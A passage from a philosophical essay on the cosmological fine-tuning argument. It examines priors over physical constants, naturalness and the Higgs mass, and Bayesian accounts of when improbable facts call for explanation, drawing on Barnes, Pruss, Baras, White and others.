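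Pruss admits that few people would risk $10,000 to win one dollar on a bet that *K* is greater than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If their reluctance is unfounded, Pruss says, we can ignore it. If it is well founded, then it is reasonable to give *K* some chance of being smaller than that, and the problem with infinity disappears. But this is not enough by itself to support the fine-tuning argument, because a distribution that gives more probability to smaller numbers might also give more to the life-permitting ones.

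Coarse tuning raises another problem. If probability is spread evenly over all positive numbers, *K* is certain to exceed any finite limit. If physicists then measured *K* as 12.4, they would have overwhelming evidence against an even spread, whether or not that value permitted life. The argument would count against chance even in a lifeless universe, so it would no longer depend on observers.

Some philosophers try to avoid zero probabilities by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If each interval one unit wide has an infinitesimal probability *i*, a window a billion units wide has a probability of a billion times *i*, so the wider window is again more probable. Pruss reports a contradiction that Timothy McGrew found in this proposal. Adding the intervals one at a time gives a total of *i* + *i* + *i* + …, while adding them in pairs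 gives 2*i* + 2*i* + 2*i* + …. The second sum is twice the first, but countable additivity requires both to equal the same total. Fumagalli points to newer theories of infinitesimal probability, which avoid the contradiction by treating infinite sums differently. These theories make wider windows more probable than narrow ones, but a billion times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal, so coarse tuning would remain overwhelming evidence against chance.

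### Limiting the range

Another reply is to deny that the range is infinite. Robin Collins limits it to values for which physicists can tell whether life would be possible. As with Leslie's fly on the wall, one can then ask how likely a constant was to have a life-permitting value, given that it fell within that range.

Colyvan and colleagues object that the limits would have to be chosen conveniently, so that the range is large enough to make the life-permitting window look small but not so large that the probability falls to zero. They joke that the choice of range itself "needs to be fine tuned". Collins's limits do have an independent basis, but it depends on what physicists can calculate. If they learned to calculate what happens over a range ten times as large and found only lifeless universes in the added part, the probability of a life-permitting constant would fall to a tenth, although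 nothing about the universe had changed. That is acceptable for an epistemic probability, which is supposed to change with information, but it means the number cannot be a permanent measure of how lucky the universe was.

Barnes looks for a limit in the theories themselves. A free parameter exists only as part of a theory, so its possible values are those for which the theory makes sense. For masses and energies, the limit is the Planck scale. A simple combination of quantum theory and general relativity implies that a particle with the Planck mass would be a black hole larger than its own quantum size. Barnes does not think this would necessarily happen, but takes it as a sign that current theories fail at that scale. Barnes also argues in *A Reasonable Little Question* that physics supplies the probabilities the fine-tuning argument needs.

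A parameter value above the Planck scale may be possible in a better theory, even if current theories are unreliable there. But if probability is spread evenly over the possible values, a higher limit would only make the known life-permitting window less probable, unless there were further windows beyond the old limit.

### Barnes's calculation

Physicists need probabilities for free parameters even when life is not the subject. To compare theories, they ask how probable the data are on each. If a theory *T* has one free parameter, α, the probability of data *D* is an average over all its possible values:

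Pr(*D* | *T*) = ∫ Pr(*D* | α, *T*) Pr(α | *T*) dα.

The first factor in the integral is the probability of the data if the parameter has a particular value. The second is the prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value before anyone measured the parameter. If the prior is uniform over a range *R*, and the data are certain when the parameter lies within a window of width Δα and impossible when it lies outside, the integral is Δα/*R*.

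Barnes illustrates this with two rival theories. One allows α to be anything between 0 and 1, and the other requires it to be exactly 0.5. A rough measurement gives 0.45 ± 0.2, a window 0.4 wide. The data then have a probability of 0.4 on the first theory and 1 on the second, so they barely distinguish between the two. A better measurement gives 0.50002 ± 0.00005. The probability on the first theory drops to 0.0001, so the data are now 10,000 times more probable on the second.

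To apply the formula to fine-tuning, Barnes replaces the data with the fact that the universe permits life. For the Higgs field's average value, *v*, the relevant quantity is *v*² divided by the square of the Planck mass. Below about 6 × 10⁻³⁵, hydrogen is unstable, and above about 10⁻³³, no nuclei hold together. With an even spread from 0 to 1, the probability of a life-permitting value is

(10⁻³³ − 6 × 10⁻³⁵) / 1 ≈ 10⁻³³.

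Barnes's upper limit is about 1.6 times the actual value of *v*. With Adams's limit of about five times the actual value, the answer would be roughly 10⁻³².

Barnes obtains a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ for a life-permitting cosmological constant. This figure is deliberately generous, because Barnes counts every universe as potentially life-permitting unless it clearly is not. The range includes negative values so large that the universe would collapse within about a minute.

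The Planck scale does not directly limit constants without units, so they need separate treatment. The electron's mass is proportional to *v* times a pure number, which would have to be about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the electron to reach the Planck mass. Barnes adds that physicists expect pure numbers to be fairly close to 1, like the factors of 2 and π in most equations. A distribution that favours numbers near 1 can cover an infinite range and still have a total probability of 1.

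Barnes concludes that the normalization problem extends beyond fine-tuning. If a theory had no usable prior for its parameters, nobody could calculate how probable the theory makes any data, so it would be untestable. Fumagalli similarly notes that the same worries affect much of cosmology and statistical mechanics. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects fine-tuning because of infinities alone, but it shows only that physicists need some prior, not that a uniform one is correct.

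Colyvan and colleagues argue that a small life-permitting range is improbable only if the probability distribution over the constants puts little probability there, and that assuming this without an independent argument for the distribution's shape begs the question. They suggest that fine-tuning might just as well be evidence that the true distribution is concentrated on life-permitting values. Barnes's framework offers a partial reply. If the distribution is concentrated there for no reason, then, as with the hypothesis that the constants had to have exactly their actual values, its low prior probability offsets its better fit. This reply does not work against a concentrated distribution that follows from some independently plausible principle.

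### How to write a parameter

Whether a spread is even also depends on which version of a parameter one chooses. Pruss describes this as a serious problem and does not claim to solve it. Physicists could write the same law using *C* = e^−*K* instead of *K*. Because *C* always lies between 0 and 1, an even spread over it adds up to one. The window from *K* = 8.0 to *K* = 20.2 then has a probability of about 0.03 per cent. If life instead required *K* to be less than 8, the probability would be 99.97 per cent. With an even spread over *K* itself, both probabilities approach zero.

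The problem is just as clear for a real constant. The table uses the wider window for *v*, from about half to five times its actual value, and takes the Planck scale as the upper limit in every row.

| Quantity with an even spread | Probability of a life-permitting value | A reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| *v*² | About 10⁻³² | Quantum corrections add to this quantity |
| *v* | About 10⁻¹⁶ | Particle masses are proportional to it |
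| log *v*, starting at 1 GeV | About 1 in 19 | It treats every factor of ten alike |

The logarithmic spread needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because zero is infinitely far down a logarithmic scale. If the lower limit were far below 1 GeV, the window would take up a smaller share of the range, and with no lower limit the normalization problem would return.

Barnes answers that if probability is spread evenly over one version of a parameter, it is spread unevenly over most others, so even spreads over both versions cannot represent the same ignorance. We need the theory's symmetries or the simplicity of its equations to help us choose between them. Barnes also borrows an argument from Collins. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, predicted the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a billion. Someone could make even this success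 look trivial by rewriting the theory in a contrived way. Since nobody takes such a rewriting seriously, physicists must already regard some ways of writing a theory as better than others.

This is persuasive against contrived quantities, but *v*, *v*² and log *v* are all ordinary ones. Choosing between them changes the answer by more than thirty powers of ten. Raising the Planck limit a thousandfold changes even the *v*² figure by only six powers of ten. To justify the smallest figure, defenders need a physical reason to spread probability over *v*².

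### Naturalness as a reason for broad priors

Particle physicists have such a reason, which they call naturalness. In quantum theory, a measured quantity is often the sum of a "bare" value, which the theory leaves free, and a correction from fluctuations in the surrounding fields. For the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the Higgs field, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the relation as

*m*² = *m*₀² + *c*Λ² + …,

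where *m* is the measured mass, *m*₀ the bare mass, *c* a number that depends on known particles, and Λ the energy up to which the theory holds. If the theory holds up to the Planck scale, the correction is enormous, but the measured mass is only 125 GeV. The bare value and the correction must therefore cancel to roughly 34 decimal places. The correction to the energy of empty space grows as Λ⁴, and the cancellation there has to be good to about 120 places. A theory is natural if it needs no such cancellation.

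Someone who knew only the size of the correction would not expect the bare value to match it so closely. If probability is spread evenly over bare values of *m*² up to about the square of the Planck mass, it is also spread evenly over the measured *m*², which makes small masses very improbable. This is why Barnes spreads probability over *v*². Barnes calls the choice conservative because a prior that peaked at the Planck scale would make life-permitting values even less likely. The improbability of small values is also why defenders of the argument often rely on the Higgs field and the cosmological constant in particular.

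Naturalness gives less support for calling the values of the other constants improbable. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a small number is natural if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical, because the symmetry then keeps quantum corrections to the number small. The electron's small mass is natural in this sense, so anyone who thinks it improbable needs another reason.

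Support for naturalness has weakened, partly because of experimental results. If the Higgs mass does not depend on a delicate cancellation, something should keep the correction small, and many physicists expected new particles to do this. The best-known proposal, supersymmetry, gives every known particle a partner whose contribution offsets its own. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have increasingly ruled out the early versions, and no rival proposal has compelling experimental support. The physicist Gian Giudice, once a champion of naturalness, has become sceptical of it as a guide. The failure to find these particles could mean either that the Higgs mass really is an improbable coincidence, which would suit defenders of fine-tuning, or that physicists were wrong to expect large values in the first place.

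The physicist Christof Wetterich argues that the cancellation has no physical significance, because the bare value depends on how it is calculated. Nobody measures the bare value and the correction separately.

In June 2026 the physicist Stefano Profumo published a broader criticism in *What Naturalness Measures*. One example is a possible dark matter particle with a slightly heavier partner. The amount of dark matter left over from the early universe depends on the gap between their masses. If physicists treat the gap as the basic parameter, the standard measure of fine-tuning is about 1.3, which counts as almost perfectly natural. If they treat the two masses as basic, it is about 48. The physics is identical, and the measures differ because a small percentage change in one of two nearly equal masses makes a large percentage change in the gap. If the partner is 5 per cent heavier, making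 it another 1 per cent heavier widens the gap by about a fifth.

Profumo still sees a reason to prefer the two masses, because the measure uses percentage changes, which become misleading for a quantity close to zero. Profumo also thinks that naturalness has a sound basis for the Higgs boson, because physicists have good reason to expect that processes at very high energies will have little effect on low-energy physics. The cosmological constant, the most dramatic example, lacks this basis. The energy of empty space has physical effects only through gravity, and physicists have no reliable theory of how gravity works at the Planck scale. The mismatch of 120 powers of ten therefore shows that their methods fail, but not that a correct calculation would have given a large value.

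Profumo adds that nobody can check a prior for the constants against experience. Physicists also assign probabilities to the unseen arrangements of molecules in a gas, but the laws of motion single out a way to weight those arrangements, and repeated experiments support it. No known law does this for the constants, and we can observe only one universe.

### Having no grounds for a value

If physics favours no value of a constant, it may be wrong to call any value improbable. Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, distinguishes between evidence that fails to support a hypothesis and evidence that supports its opposite. A theory that does not constrain a constant's value gives us no grounds to expect that value either to permit life or to prevent it.

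Ordinary probabilities tend to hide this difference. Suppose a constant could have any of a hundred values, only one of which permits life, and we know nothing that favours any of them. If we assign each value a probability of 0.01, the probability that the constant does not permit life is 0.99. We had no reason to favour any value, yet we are now almost certain that the constant does not permit life. Norton calls this step the "inductive disjunctive fallacy" because it turns neutral support for many possibilities into strong support for the claim that one of them is true.

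Fumagalli replies that a theory may favour some values of a constant without fixing it exactly. That is fair where there is a specific reason to favour them, such as the corrections to the Higgs mass. Pruss's bomb example is harder for Norton to answer, since people who know nothing about where a bomb will go off are surely right not to worry about their own street. But they also know how to compare places by size, and a street is a small part of the world by any sensible measure. For a constant, using log *v* instead of *v*² can turn a tiny region into a substantial one. Norton's objection is therefore strongest for constants where physicists have no agreed scale.

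*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) argues that Bayesians can represent this kind of ignorance after all, by using a family of probability distributions instead of a single one. This approach is known as imprecise credence. For someone who is completely ignorant about a constant, the family might include every possible distribution. Some of these put almost all their probability inside the life-permitting window and others almost none, so the probability of a life-permitting value could be anything from 0 to 1. This person has no reason to call a life-permitting universe improbable. Imprecise probabilities help the fine-tuning argument only if there is a reason to exclude the distributions that favour life.

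### Improbable on every reasonable distribution

Defenders can therefore claim that life-permitting values are improbable on every reasonable distribution, without choosing a single one. Fumagalli thinks theory and evidence narrow the choice of distributions enough to support this claim for at least some constants, even if we don't assume that all values are equally likely.

Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, offer a way to test such claims. They reject the finite ranges that Collins and Barnes use and allow constants to take any value. To choose a distribution, they use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the one that assumes least beyond what is already known. If all we know is that a constant is positive and has a certain average, μ, this is the exponential distribution, which starts high at zero and falls away steadily. The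 probability of a window from *a* to *b* is then

e^(−*a*/μ) − e^(−*b*/μ).

Nobody knows what μ should be. We cannot reliably estimate it from the constant's measured value, because we could only have measured a life-permitting value. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues therefore find the μ that makes the life-permitting window as probable as possible. If the probability is tiny even then, they call the tuning fine. Otherwise, they call it coarse.

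A constant that has to stay within 1 per cent of some value has a maximum probability of about 0.7 per cent. If the upper end of the window is ten times the lower end, as it roughly is for *v*, the maximum is about 70 per cent. The maximum depends on the width of the window relative to the values inside it, so a distant limit such as the Planck scale makes no difference. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues find that the ratio of the gravitational constant to the square of the universe's expansion rate is finely tuned under some versions of their assumptions, but that the size of the ripples in the early universe is not.

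The test favors the chance hypothesis, because it uses whichever average μ makes life-permitting values most probable. A large maximum means only that the test has not shown life-permitting values to be improbable, not that they are probable. When the window extends down to zero, the maximum is always 1, because μ can be arbitrarily small. This is true of the cosmological constant if we consider only positive values, since its window then runs from zero to a few hundred times the actual value.

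The result changes if physics sets a lower limit on μ. Even the lower of Adams's predictions for the energy of empty space is about 10⁵⁴ times the actual value. If μ is at least that large, the probability of a life-permitting value is at most a few hundred divided by 10⁵⁴, or less than one in 10⁵¹. This holds for every exponential distribution with such an average, regardless of the Planck scale. But it depends on the predicted energy being a guide to what we should have expected, which Profumo denies.

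## When an improbable fact calls for explanation

If you toss a fair coin a hundred times, every possible sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Yet people would suspect the coin if it landed heads every time or strictly alternated between heads and tails, and not if it produced an irregular sequence. Low probability alone therefore does not make a fact call for explanation. Even if life-permitting constants are extremely improbable on the chance hypothesis, defenders of the fine-tuning argument still have to show that such constants are like the hundred heads rather than the irregular sequence.

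In one sense the jumbled sequence has an explanation too. Each toss started with a certain speed and height, and the laws of mechanics determined how the coin landed. But Baras (2022), in *Calling for Explanation*, points out that the sequence could be a coincidence even if we knew all such facts. After a hundred heads, we suspect that all the results have a single cause, such as a coin with two heads.

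### Surprise, curiosity and evidence

People use "calls for explanation" in at least three senses. Sometimes they mean that a fact is surprising. Surprise is a poor guide to whether something happened by chance, because someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery is astonished but has no reason to suspect that the draw was rigged. And if a coin has landed heads a thousand times, another head surprises nobody, yet it would be foolish to attribute the run to luck.

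Sometimes people who say that a fact calls for explanation mean that they would like to understand it and think it worth trying. This can be reasonable even when nothing suggests that an explanation exists. The philosophers Huw Price and Craig Callender have long disagreed about whether the orderly state of the early universe calls for explanation. Baras concludes that they were arguing about different claims. Price meant that physicists should try to explain it, while Callender denied that leaving it unexplained always counts seriously against a theory, so both could be right.

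In the third sense, a fact calls for explanation if it gives us reason to think it is not a coincidence, and so to doubt any theory that would make it one. Other evidence can outweigh this reason. The fine-tuning argument depends on this sense because it is an argument for rejecting chance.

### Facts that cast doubt on their own background

In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), the philosopher Paul Horwich proposes that a fact is surprising if it greatly lowers the probability of the assumptions that made it seem improbable. If ten rolls of a die give 5555555555, the result is improbable for a fair die and makes it hard to believe that the die is fair. The sequence 1642346124 is just as improbable but gives no reason to doubt that the die is fair.

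George Schlesinger and David Harker objected that you can be surprised even when doubt is impossible. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that a die is fair, and it then lands on five ten times in a row. You would be more surprised than ever, but you would not doubt that it was fair. Baras (2018) replies in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?* that this example concerns only the psychological sense of surprise. If you are certain that the die is fair, you should conclude that the ten fives were a coincidence, as Horwich's account implies.

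Baras raises a different problem, which concerns why ten fives make us doubt the die. A natural answer is that the fives are unlikely to be a coincidence, as they would have to be if the die were fair. On this answer, we doubt the die because the fives call for explanation. Horwich's account instead implies that the fives call for explanation because they make us doubt the die. It therefore cannot support an argument that starts from the claim that fine-tuning calls for explanation and concludes that we should reject chance. To establish that claim, we would first have to show that fine-tuning discredits chance, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Horwich's account may still pick out the right facts, but it does not explain why they count against chance.

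### Extraordinary types

Schlesinger proposes in *The Sweep of Probability* (1991) that a fact calls for explanation if it belongs to an improbable type. Twenty rolls of a die are as likely to give 12345612345612345612 as 21454523332651115654, but the first sequence is orderly, and very few possible sequences are. The same holds for a hundred tosses of a coin. At most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences consist of a block of ten or fewer tosses repeated to the end, so the chance of getting any of them is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷, while a disorderly sequence of some kind is almost certain.

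Baras develops this idea in a draft paper, *Calling for Explanation: An Extraordinary Account*. One advantage of the account is that it covers facts that show no order, whereas Thomas Nagel holds that regularities and patterns call for explanation. If you throw a stone and it darts up, down, left and right at random, its path has no pattern but clearly calls for explanation, because stones hardly ever move like that. Whether a fact seems extraordinary also depends on what we know. If repeated rolls of a ten-sided die give 314159265359, only people who recognise pi to eleven decimal places will suspect anything.

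The obvious difficulty is that every sequence belongs to some improbable type, even if that type contains only that sequence. Schlesinger needs to limit the account to relevant types but gives no rule for identifying them, saying only that working scientists have no trouble doing so. The draft defends this omission by pointing to similar gaps elsewhere. An insurer must choose a comparison group to estimate how likely a healthy 51-year-old man who does not exercise is to live another eleven years. No theory settles the choice, but insurers still make useful estimates.

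The draft concedes that the account is hard to test without such a rule, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by denying that the type is relevant. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets, and the winner is the only left-handed dentist who bought one. A win by a left-handed dentist is a very improbable type of result, but nobody would suspect that the draw was rigged. Schlesinger could reply that this type is not relevant, but the best reason for saying so seems to be that nobody is likely to rig a lottery in favour of left-handed dentists. That is a judgement about rival hypotheses, which the account was supposed to do without.

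If the constants could have had almost any values, a universe with observers is of an extraordinary type. The draft argues that this still gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another, because a designer, or a mechanism that produces universes, would be just as extraordinary. But a rival theory would be no improvement on chance only if its prior probability were about as small as the probability of observers given chance. Some rivals might meet this condition, though calling both the rival and a universe with observers "extraordinary" does not show that they do.

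### A good explanation within reach

Other philosophers look at the possible explanations. According to Peter van Inwagen's principle, as summarised in the blog post *Van Inwagen's Criticisms of the Design Argument* (2008), it is unreasonable to say that something happened by chance if three conditions hold: it was only one of many possibilities, some explanation of it would be a good one if true, and no equally good explanation is available for the other possibilities.

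Van Inwagen illustrates the idea with a bundle of 1,048,576 straws of different lengths. You must draw one, and you will die unless it is the shortest. You draw the shortest. You may suspect that someone arranged the draw to save you, even though you had to draw some straw and a fair draw was as likely to produce this one as any other. No comparable story would explain your drawing, say, the 312,057th longest. If you had thought beforehand that there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone had fixed the draw to save you, the odds that someone did are now more than 1,000 to 1.

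The third condition rules out some silly explanations. A demon who loves the sequence 1642346124 would explain why a die produced it, but we can just as easily imagine a demon who loves any other sequence. The principle does not, however, require the explanation to be at all likely. Suppose the winner of a million-ticket lottery has an aunt who says she can steer the balls with spells, and no other player has such an aunt. Her powers would explain the win, and nothing similar would have explained anyone else's. All three conditions hold, but it is still reasonable to think the winner was just lucky. If the probability that the aunt has these powers was one in a trillion before the draw, the win raises it to only about one in a million.

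Leslie suggests in *Universes* that the main reason to think a fact needs explaining is that we glimpse a "tidy" explanation for it. In one example, a silk merchant holds up a piece of cloth with a thumb on one spot. The thumb had to be somewhere, but if we find that it was covering a hole, we immediately see why it was there.

We can have good reason to expect an explanation without being able to think of one, though. Baras describes shaking a container of stones and finding that the small ones always end up at the bottom. You should conclude that this is no coincidence, even if you have no idea why it happens. Being able to think of a tidy explanation is also not enough to justify expecting one. If rolling a die produced the digits 613251436253, a demon fond of that number would explain the result, but if the demon has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, thinking of it should not change anyone's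 mind.

It is natural to add that the explanation must have a prior probability that is not negligible. Horwich includes this condition when describing how a surprising fact may point to a rival hypothesis that would make it highly probable. Baras shows that none of these terms can have a fixed numerical meaning. The probability of a fact *E* must be at least as great as the part of it that comes from a rival *K*, so

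Pr(*E* | *K*) ≤ Pr(*E*) / Pr(*K*).

If *E* has a probability of 0.001 and *K* has a prior probability of 0.01, the probability of *E* given *K* is at most 0.1. *E* can be very improbable overall and highly probable given *K* only if the prior of *K* is also very low. Whether a prior is "negligible" therefore depends on how improbable the fact *E* is.

### Facts that point to an agent

Roger White uses the example of a monkey that types "My name is Curious George". Any other string of the same length was equally improbable, but this one is what a person might want to write, so we suspect that somebody trained the monkey or tampered with the keyboard. In a 2007 paper, White argues that if we ruled out intelligent design, we would no longer have reason to deny that we owe our existence to chance. If this is right, people who reject a designer cannot use how remarkable life is as a reason to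 propose many universes instead.

We have good reason to suspect some facts because of an agent's aims, but others call for explanation without suggesting an agent. The stones in the container, for example, become sorted without anyone arranging them. Baras also imagines walking along a shore in Alaska and finding pebbles arranged in similar rings for as far as he can see. We would expect a natural process to be responsible, because natural processes often produce simple shapes.

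White (2005) argues in *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* that a good explanation should be stable, meaning that if it is true, the fact could not easily have failed to occur. This broader idea covers both agents and natural processes. A two-headed coin gives a stable explanation of a hundred heads, but a record of how fast each toss of an ordinary coin spun does not, because a slightly different flick would have produced a tail. We hope to find a stable explanation for a striking fact, but we still need a way to tell which facts are likely to have one.

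### Working out the odds for a coin

Bayes's rule accounts for all these cases without treating any fact as special. Suppose that before the first toss, you think there is one chance in a million that the coin has two heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while a fair coin does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. After 20 heads in a row, the odds are about even. After 30 they are more than 1,000 to 1, and after 100 they are about 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.

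Now suppose the result is a jumble. If a trickster had rigged the coin to give exactly this sequence, the result would have been certain, but before the tosses we had no reason to expect a trickster to choose this sequence over any other. If the probability that the coin was rigged to give some fixed sequence is one in a million, and we divide it equally among all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, each gets 10⁻⁶/2¹⁰⁰. The result favours rigging for this particular sequence over a fair coin by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which exactly cancels the division, so the odds that someone rigged the coin are still about one to a million.

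If a coin alternates between heads and tails, we may have no idea why. Suppose we give a probability of only one in a billion to the vague hypothesis that something makes the coin repeat a short pattern, and divide that probability equally among the 2,046 patterns counted earlier. The alternating sequence still makes the hypothesis overwhelmingly probable.

| Result of 100 tosses | Rival to a fair coin | Prior probability of the rival | Odds for the rival afterwards |
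|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | The coin has two heads | 1 in a million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1 |
| Heads and tails alternating | Something makes the coin repeat a short pattern | 1 in a billion, shared among 2,046 patterns | 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| A jumble | Someone rigged the coin to give one fixed sequence | 1 in a million, shared among 2¹⁰⁰ sequences | 1 to a million |

The aunt's spells and the demons fail as explanations because their prior probabilities are too low. The sorted stones make us suspicious because we already know that physical processes often sort things. Even a jumbled sequence can be suspicious. Nobody would question twenty rolls of a die that came up 42321261124654416224, unless someone had written down those digits beforehand. The probability of a match by chance is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵, and a trick would make a match far more likely.

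These results depend on giving more prior probability to simple or meaningful sequences than to any particular jumble. Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, argues that experience justifies this, because natural constraints often produce simple patterns and people who interfere tend to produce results that mean something to them.

### Baras's sceptical conclusion

Baras uses this Bayesian account to argue against the "striking principle", which says that some facts are striking and that we have reason to doubt any theory that implies a striking fact has no explanation. Philosophers usually defend the principle with examples involving coins, monkeys and pebbles. But if we can reach the right verdict in each example by assessing hypotheses in the ordinary way, the examples don't support a separate principle. The principle would also need a definition of "striking", and Baras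 finds problems with all the existing ones.

In *Calling for Explanation* (2022), Baras extends this search for a definition and finds no single property that all striking facts share. According to the book's abstract, he concludes that the phrase "calling for explanation" is a figure of speech "without a fixed meaning". Nick Bostrom had reached a similar view two decades earlier. According to a review of his book *Anthropic Bias*, he would abandon "vague talk" of what makes events surprising, though the reviewer was not satisfied with this.

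If Baras is right, fine-tuning may still be evidence against chance, but calling it striking is not enough to establish that. Defenders of the argument have to argue that some alternative to chance makes fine-tuning more probable and was credible enough before fine-tuning was considered. This is harder than it is for coins, because we have experience of coins and tricksters but none of how universes begin. Baras traces this worry to David Hume, who raised a similar objection to an older version of the argument from design.

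One could try to avoid the problem by saying that a theory that explains a fact always has some advantage over one that doesn't. Baras accepts that this is plausible but replies that the advantage may be tiny, as it is when someone explains a jumbled sequence of die rolls by positing an invisible being who likes that exact sequence. Every theory leaves countless such sequences unexplained.

### Replies to Baras

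Bhogal (2024), in a review of *Calling for Explanation*, doubts that experience can justify as much as Baras claims. Scientists may believe that simple patterns usually have explanations partly because they have always refused to accept such patterns as coincidences. If so, using their record to justify that refusal would be circular. Bhogal also points out that every simple pattern of coin tosses he has seen was probably due to chance.

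One of Bhogal's main examples is the oldest light in the universe, which has a temperature of about 2.725 degrees above absolute zero in every direction. Cosmologists considered this uniformity a serious problem before inflation offered an explanation, but Bhogal notes that they would not have been troubled if the temperatures had looked random. Scientists therefore do treat some facts as more in need of explanation than others, though the example doesn't show that they need a separate principle to do so. Things that touch each other tend to reach the same temperature, so the uniformity was good evidence that some physical process had evened out the temperature, even before anyone knew which process it was.

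Baras's own book contains a better example for Bhogal. Suppose physicists could see the shapes of subatomic particles and found a beautiful poem in a familiar language on every one. This would obviously call for explanation, although we have no experience from which to judge how often particles carry poems. Baras admits to having no full account of the case. But we do know from experience that poems in human languages come from people or from things people have made. By contrast, we know of nothing that sets the constants, whether or not it aims to produce observers.

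White goes further and suggests that some facts call for explanation regardless of our experience. In 1802 William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath and inferring that it had a maker. On White's reading, even someone who had never seen a machine could reasonably draw this conclusion. Baras doubts that we can test this claim by imagining such a case. Nobody has ever known only that a die landed 123456123456, without knowing how dice usually fall or even what falling is, so it is hard to say what such a person ought to think.

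Bhogal also objects that Baras argues by rejecting one definition of "striking" after another until none is left, a test that most philosophical concepts would fail. This is a fair reason to keep the concept, but the fine-tuning argument also needs a reason to think that fine-tuning in particular counts against chance, and some account of how strongly.

### Testing the argument's last premise

Fumagalli agrees that the fine-tuning argument does not require all facts that call for explanation to share a property. In his version, the third premise refers only to fine-tuning and goes directly from comparing two likelihoods to rejecting chance. He defends this step with the example of a monkey that types the 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* without a mistake. He argues that we should look for an explanation even if we cannot think how anyone could have made the monkey do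 it.

The monkey is a persuasive example because interference by humans is not very improbable to begin with. The premise leaves out such prior probabilities, which can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a mint produces a billion coins, exactly one of which has two heads, and a machine tosses each coin 20 times. About 954 of the ordinary coins will land heads every time. If you pick up a coin that landed heads every time, that result was about a million times more probable for the two-headed coin than for an ordinary one, but the chance that you are holding the two-headed coin is only about 1 in 955.

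Baras states the condition exactly. A fact *E* makes the chance hypothesis *C* less probable than not only if

Pr(*E* | not *C*) / Pr(*E* | *C*) > Pr(*C*) / Pr(not *C*).

In words, the ratio of the likelihoods has to be greater than the prior odds in favour of chance.

Fumagalli's requirement that rivals be plausible at first sight partly meets this condition, but how plausible they have to be depends on the disputed probabilities of life-permitting constants. Suppose a rival gives fine-tuning a probability of 0.1. If chance gives it a probability of 10⁻³², as it does when probability is spread evenly over the square of the Higgs field's value, the rival can end up more probable than chance even if its prior odds relative to chance were only slightly better than 1 to 10³¹. If chance gives it a probability of 1 in 19, as it does on the logarithmic scale that starts at 1 GeV, the rival must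 start out more than half as probable as chance.

The other weakness is that "not chance" covers a mixture of rival hypotheses. Fumagalli groups them together because their supporters all think fine-tuning calls for explanation, but that agreement does not make fine-tuning equally probable under each hypothesis. The table below uses invented numbers to compare the chance hypothesis with an unknown physical law that has no tendency to favour observers and with a rival that does favour them.

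| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of fine-tuning | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 1 in a million | 0.05% |
| Unknown law, indifferent to observers | 49% | 1 in a million | 0.05% |
| Rival that favours observers | 1% | 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

Together, the two alternatives to chance make fine-tuning about 2,000 times more probable than chance does. But the unknown law, which started with almost all of their combined prior probability, makes fine-tuning no more probable than chance does, so the result doesn't support someone's expectation of such a law. If the third hypothesis had a prior probability of only one in a billion, with the unknown law taking up the difference, the probability of chance would stay at 50 per cent.

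Anyone making the argument therefore cannot stay entirely neutral between the alternatives to chance, because it works only if at least one specific alternative, or a group of them, has both a high enough likelihood and a high enough prior probability.

Critics can use this to revive an old objection. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum points out that every explanation leaves something unexplained, so we might as well stop at the constants. Fumagalli answers that it matters where we stop, because science often advances by reducing the kinds of fact we have to accept as brute. But he grants that a hypothesis with fewer brute facts is not always more probable. He also argues that accepting a rival is no more arbitrary than accepting chance, since no clear empirical evidence supports chance either. Even if he is right, this does not give any rival the prior probability it needs.

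We can repair the premise by comparing each rival hypothesis with chance separately, using both prior probability and likelihood. Defenders of the argument then have to name the rival and justify both numbers.

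## Whether the existence of observers is such a fact

Every possible universe has features that few others share. Ours contains painite, a very rare mineral that can form only if zirconium exists and hot rock cools under the right conditions. The range of constants that permits painite is therefore presumably at least as narrow as the range that permits observers, yet nobody concludes that the universe is tuned for painite. If the existence of observers is evidence against the chance hypothesis and the existence of painite is not, the reason must be something other than improbability.

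The philosopher John Earman mocked the fine-tuning argument on these grounds in 1987. He imagined a species of mud worms who discover that they would die out if mud conducted heat slightly differently. The worms find mud's conductivity remarkable only because they depend on it, and people may be making the same mistake about the constants.

Earman's joke works partly because it is about mud. The conductivity of mud is not a constant of nature, and natural selection would have adapted the worms to whatever mud there was, whereas nothing could adapt to a universe of hydrogen. But the charge of bias also applies to the constants. Klaas Landsman's *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, which uses Earman's worms as its motto, compares the constants to a shuffled deck that comes out in order, suit by suit. The result amazes us only because we already thought of that order as special. Similarly, the comparison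 with cards applies only if someone has already marked certain constants as "life-permitting" and treated the mark as important.

But a result can be remarkable even when you have a personal stake in it. Derek Parfit compared two narrow escapes in *Why anything?*, an essay in the London Review of Books (1998). In one, a thousand people face death, and you win a lottery that saves one of them. In the other, you will be shot unless your gaoler picks the longest of a thousand straws, and he does. You have the same stake and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving in both cases. Only the straw draw should make you suspect that someone rigged the result, because the lottery was certain to save somebody, while 999 of the straws would have saved nobody.

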